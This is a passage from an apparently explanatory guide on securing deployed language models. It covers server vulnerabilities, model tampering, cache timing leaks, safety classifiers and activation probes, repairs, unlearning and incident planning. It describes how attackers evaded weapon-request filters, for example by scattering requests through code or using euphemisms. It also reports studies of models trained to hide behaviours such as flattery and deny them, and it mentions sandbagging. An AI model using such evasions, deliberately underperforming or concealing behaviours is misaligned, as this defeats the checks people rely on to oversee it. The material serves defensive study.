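- vLLM could accept a prompt as a ready-made array of numbers instead of text. A malformed array could crash the server and might let an attacker run code (CVE-2025-62164, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities).
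- A faulty image sent to vLLM produced an error that disclosed a memory address. Combined with a flaw in a video-decoding library, this could let an attacker take control by submitting a video (CVE-2026-22778).

The developers of Triton and vLLM have fixed these three flaws, but operators still have to install the fixes. RAND's SL3 allows seven days for critical updates to production systems. Operators can also avoid much of the risk in advance by disabling features they don't need, such as video input and numerical prompts for a text-only assistant, and by keeping messages between components on a private network that customers can't reach. A separate gateway can check each customer's identity and the size and form of each request before it reaches the inference server. With a hosted model, the provider is responsible for all of this, which is probably the strongest security argument for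 a small team to use one.

### Changes to a running model

An attacker who takes over a server may want to alter the model rather than steal it. They could replace the weights, edit the system prompt, or make the server insert a link into selected answers. These attacks threaten a self-hosted public model as much as a secret one.

RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of all security-relevant software and frequently comparing the running systems with it. An operator can do the same for the weights, tokeniser and chat template. But comparing files will not reveal a change made in memory after the server loaded those files. Restarting from verified files removes such a change but does not fix the flaw that let the attacker in.

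The replay check for hidden data also works for detecting an altered model, since such a model chooses different tokens. Rinberg and colleagues cite a test in which the check distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A change that affects only rare prompts could escape a check that replays a small sample of answers.

Customers of a hosted service usually can't verify an answer by replaying it, because they lack the seed and weights. If the host claims to serve a public model, customers can run their own copy and statistically compare many of its answers with the host's. This can reveal that the host has substituted a cheaper model, but it can't confirm that any particular answer is genuine.

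### Customers who share a server

When customers share a server, one can learn another's prompts without breaking in. To save work, inference servers store the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. An attacker can send a guess, time the response, and learn whether someone recently sent a prompt with that opening. By extending correct guesses, the attacker may recover more of the prompt.

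vLLM's developers acknowledged this as a low-severity flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-46570). The attacker needs precise timing and good guesses, so it threatens a standard form with one secret field more than a free-form letter. vLLM lets an operator attach a secret value to each customer's requests, so that only requests with the same value share stored work. The operator has to switch this on, and gives up some of the saving.

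Stronger isolation requires separate machines. At SL3, RAND recommends that devices holding valuable weights run nothing for other organisations, which rules out many ordinary cloud arrangements. The appliance shop can reasonably use one server for all its own customers if it separates the cache by customer. A hospital and an insurer that share a host have more reason to pay for separate machines.

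### Requests that exhaust the server

Language models are easy to overload because one request can cost thousands of times as much as another. Besides computing time, each request occupies memory for the keys and values, the intermediate results that the model keeps for every token it has read or written:

memory per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 0.33 MB of memory, so a request with 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB. On a server with four 80 GB graphics processors, the weights leave at most 180 GB free. Five such requests would nearly fill that space, and a limit of ten requests a minute would let a single customer send all five.

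Operators therefore need to limit tokens as well as requests. They can cap the length of prompts and answers, the number of requests each customer has running at once, and the time each request may take. An agent also needs a maximum number of steps, because a planted instruction or a confusing error message can make it loop. For the appliance shop, a limit of 8,000 tokens would fit a ticket and several pages from a manual, and keep each request to about 2.6 GB of memory.

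When a provider hosts the model, the provider has to keep the servers running, but the shop pays for the tokens. If the shop rents servers that scale automatically, it also pays for the added load, so an attack that would once have caused an outage can produce a large bill instead. The shop should set a hard spending limit and decide beforehand what customers will see when it is reached, such as a contact form.

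## Testing, monitoring and repair with and without the weights

Once a model is in service, somebody has to test it for faults, watch for attacks and fix problems. Anyone who can prompt the model can do part of this work, but the rest requires the weights.

### How much more the deeper tests find

Every developer can do black-box testing, which needs only prompts and answers. It can show that a model misbehaves, but not how badly it could, because testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. Developers with the weights can also use gradients to search for harmful prompts, disturb the model's internal activations, or fine-tune a copy to see which abilities return.

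*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct treated with eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge. The researchers tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with activations or weights. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions about this knowledge that the model answered correctly. Guessing would score about 0.25.

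| Removal method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning brought back nearly everything that representation rerouting had suppressed, though a tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that the method had worked almost perfectly. TAR held up best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently. Some of the prompt attacks used gradients, which require the weights, so a customer without them might have found even less.

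These results matter most to anyone who publishes weights or lets customers fine-tune. Providers of hosted models can also use the fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve, because fine-tuning attacks recovered more than the best prompt attack in these experiments. That pattern comes from one base model and one subject and may not hold elsewhere.

White-box tests can also reveal bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes shifting a model's activations along a direction that represents a concept, then checking whether the model's decisions change. This method often revealed substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests showed little. Tests with a different set of altered prompts confirmed the bias.

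Access to the weights helps less when the tester doesn't know what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One white-box tool, which steers the model's activations towards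 honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored a useful tool or failed to separate the evidence from the noise. A better agent might get more from the same tools. The most successful tool requires control over the exact text that reaches the model being investigated. Self-hosting developers always have this control, but hosted chat services often add the chat format themselves, so their customers may be unable to use the best "black-box" method.

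A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of December 2025* reports that in one auditing exercise, only fine-tuning on the same kind of task reliably removed sandbagging, and attempts to detect it raised false alarms.

Having the weights therefore helps more with finding the worst a model could do than with finding hidden behavior. Customers of a hosted model can ask the provider whether it ran fine-tuning tests, and focus their own testing on trying a wide variety of prompts, which another model can write.

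### Text filters and activation probes

A text filter is a second model that reads the prompts and answers of the first. Any developer can put one around a hosted model, but reading everything twice is expensive. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed. The simplest kind gives each token a score:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token, and the probe learns w and b from labelled examples. The function σ keeps p between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alert if p passes a threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

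Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted to block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their older system used one filter for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across a long piece of code, or by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. A filter that checked both together was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation.

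In the final design, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a text filter. The system then combines the two scores, which works well partly because probes and text filters make different mistakes. The table compares the four versions and gives each one's cost relative to the oldest.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers | Live traffic refused |
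|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system needs only about 1% more computing and would refuse one request in 2,000. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the two-filter system above, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. Experts outside the testing programme broke the two-filter system completely, though it took a lot of work and automated tools.

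Hacking is harder to monitor because legitimate security work looks much like an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that a simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. A probe that used the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3.0%.

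That improved probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text filter, missed 8.7%. But when another model had rewritten the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Gemini missed 20.7%. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the estimates had wide uncertainty. Google has since put probes of this kind into its live Gemini service.

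In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report the best result so far for a probe. They built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and they trained it on over a million labelled passages from agent sessions. They compared it with several text filters, including the large open model Kimi K3, setting each to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

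| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 as a text filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged in the same test | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless real coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Harmful single requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful passage, which helps a system step in at the right moment. The two were almost equal at deciding whether a session contained any harm. Kimi K3 also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary coding work, where it judged whole sessions. A service with 10,000 such sessions a day would get about 56 false alarms from the probe and three from Kimi K3. The comparison also favours the probe because it had a million training examples, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions.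 A text filter trained on the same examples might have done much better.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already beaten Beam's own safeguards. With the probe, the share of attack attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never faced the probe, and the earlier results on prompt injection give reason not to rely on tests with fixed attacks. Even against these fixed attacks, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

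A probe needs little computation but still slows a server slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on an extra GPU reduced Beam's output by 0.6%. Running it on one of the GPUs already serving Beam reduced output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Building a monitor or receiving one

Customers of a hosted model can't read its activations, so they can benefit from a probe only if the provider runs one, and they usually can't adjust it. The provider's monitors concentrate on dangers such as weapons and hacking, and are unlikely to detect someone trying to trick the appliance shop into giving a refund. The shop has to write its own text filter to catch such attempts.

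By contrast, developers who download a model can build any monitor they like, but they start with none because the provider's filters stay on the provider's servers. Callahan (2026) made this point in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* when Kimi K3's weights came out in July, days after a British and American assessment had found its safeguards inadequate.

To build a probe, a team collects labelled conversations, runs them through its model, saves the activations and trains a classifier on them. It then has to connect the probe to its serving software. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for vLLM and SGLang. Training takes little compute, but most small teams have few real attacks to train on.

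Some research addresses this shortage. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied spam and dishonesty and found that, with very few examples of the bad behaviour, adding many examples of good behaviour worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing, which gives the model a monitoring question and then reads its activations. This method needs less training data but more computation each time it runs.

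A probe is trained on a particular model, so a team that fine-tunes or replaces that model has to test the probe again and probably retrain it, but can often keep a text filter. For most self-hosting teams, it makes sense to start with a text filter and keep a reviewed sample of its decisions. If the filter later becomes too slow or expensive, the team can train a probe on those decisions.

### Choosing a repair

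When a test, a monitor or an angry customer reveals that a model is poisoned, leaking or easy to exploit, the developer has roughly six options:

| Repair | With a hosted model | With the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the input or output | Yes | Yes | Attackers can change the wording |
| Change the application | Yes | Yes | The model itself stays faulty |
| Roll back to an older version | If the provider still offers it | Yes | The older version may have other faults |
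| Fine-tune the fault away | If the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes | The fault may survive out of sight |
| Unlearn specific data | Provider only | Yes | The data may come back |
| Retrain on cleaned data | Own fine-tuning data only | If the developer has the data | Cost, and some bad data may remain |

A developer can usually carry out the first two within hours. If the shop learns that a phrase triggers a backdoor, it can block the phrase at once, but a fragment or a variant may still trigger it. Removing the model's ability to issue refunds is cruder but protects against every trigger, including ones nobody has found. Both give the shop time to choose a lasting repair.

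Rolling back removes a fault completely if the older version predates it. The developer must have kept that version, along with the prompt and settings that worked with it. A team that keeps its fine-tuning in a separate adapter can switch the adapter off. The shop may also need to restore an earlier copy of its document index, because a clean model will still repeat a returns policy planted there.

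Fine-tuning is attractive because it keeps everything else the model has learned, but the tests on backdoors and misalignment showed that it often makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. A developer who repairs a model this way should test it with prompts similar to those that triggered the original fault, and leave the block in place.

Retraining without the bad data is the most dependable way to deal with poisoned examples or a leaked record, and it takes far less compute for an adapter than for a base model. It works only if the developer finds every harmful example and every copy of the record, and it does not remove faults inherited from the base model.

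### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Unlearning tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without the expense of retraining. One simple method minimises:

L = L_keep − λ · L_forget

L_keep is the model's error on data it should still handle well, and L_forget is its error on the data to remove. Subtracting L_forget rewards the model for doing worse on the data to remove, and λ sets how strongly. This is easy to overdo. In tests by Che and colleagues, a model trained this way lost the biology knowledge but also struggled with basic fluency. Other methods disturb the model's activations on the unwanted subject.

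Most of the evidence suggests that current unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. Che and colleagues could undo the unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that three methods stopped a model from giving the unwanted answers, but small decoders could still recover those answers from its activations. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reaches the same general conclusion.

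Some of these tests are weaker evidence of failed unlearning than they appear. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on the text that was supposed to be forgotten, the model will learn it even if it had never seen it before. A fair test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data, as *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does. Its method resisted relearning better than several others but not as well as retraining, which suggests that traces of the data remained.

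Recovering knowledge without using the deleted text is stronger evidence that it was never removed. *KUDA* (2026) cites work in which supposedly removed knowledge returned after fine-tuning on data the model was meant to keep, or after storing the weights at lower precision. Neither step supplies the missing facts, so the model must still have contained them.

Newer methods are better but don't fully solve the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to existing methods mostly changing the dominant patterns in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. Changing the minor patterns instead reduced how much knowledge came back. The method in *BLADE* (2026) got the best overall score among eight methods in one test, but it also became less effective when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the removed data.

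Personal data is a particular worry because, according to *PrivUn* (2026), attackers may need only a few of the original records to recover the rest. They can sometimes do this by putting those records in the prompt. The usual benchmarks miss this because they only test what someone could learn from the model's ordinary answers.

Unlearning may be a useful stopgap when outsiders can only send prompts, as with the hosted models, since the best prompt attack raised the score for representation rerouting only from 0.26 to 0.28. It offers little protection for a model whose weights are public. A team that self-hosts can also undo its own repair by accident. Compressing the model to fit a cheaper graphics card may bring back a customer's record that the team had unlearned, so the team should repeat the leak test on the compressed version. Unlearning is also weak evidence that a company has honoured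 a request to erase someone's data.

### Updates and fixed versions

A provider that finds a new jailbreak can fix its model once and protect every customer the same day. But it can also change the model's behaviour without asking them. An update meant to reduce harmful answers could make the shop's assistant refuse to discuss oven cleaner, or change the layout of a refund request so that the shop's software rejects it.

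A self-hosted model doesn't change unless the team running it changes it. This makes its behaviour easier to predict and its faults easier to reproduce, but a known attack keeps working until someone acts. A team that runs its own model therefore needs a named person who follows the publisher's announcements and has time to test replacements.

Version pinning gives hosted customers some of the same stability. The application requests one exact version of the model instead of the newest, if the provider offers this, as ETSI recommends. Pinning only postpones the change, because providers retire old versions. A provider may also adjust the filters around a pinned model. Whether or not they host the model, developers should record the system prompt, tool definitions, document index, sampling settings and filter thresholds as well as the model version, because a change to any of these can produce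 a fault that looks like a change in the model.

### Regression tests, logs and incident plans

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that the developer runs before every change. The shop's set might include ordinary questions about kettles, refund requests to reject, old attacks, and harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse. The developer should add a case for each past incident. Where possible, ordinary code should check the result, for example by confirming that no refund was requested.

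A language model's answers can vary between runs, so running the test set once proves little. If the model resists all 300 independent attempts at an attack, its true failure rate could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence). With 200 cases and a pass rate near 95%, the score will typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points from one random set of cases to another, so a two-point drop on a new set may be chance. Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise.

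When something goes wrong, the developer needs to know which version of the model answered, which documents it read, which tools it called and what scores the filters gave. A self-hosting team that saved the weights and settings can replay the request and examine the model's activations. A developer using a hosted model can only send the request again, and may not be able to do that if the provider has retired the version.

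The shop should write its incident plan before it needs one, and it can be short:

1. Switch off the dangerous tool or the whole assistant, using a control that doesn't depend on the model.
2. Save the logs, model version, prompt and document index before anyone changes them.
3. Work out which customers and actions the fault affected, and reverse any wrong refunds.
4. Tell the provider or the model's publisher, and any customers whose data leaked.
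5. Choose a repair, run the regression tests and add the new attack to them.
6. Bring the assistant back for a small share of customers first, and watch the logs.

The plan should name a contact at the provider and the people who can take each step, including outside office hours. Hosted customers depend on the provider's contact for the fourth step and for any repair to the model itself. They can carry out the first step alone, and they should practise it, because an untested switch may not work.
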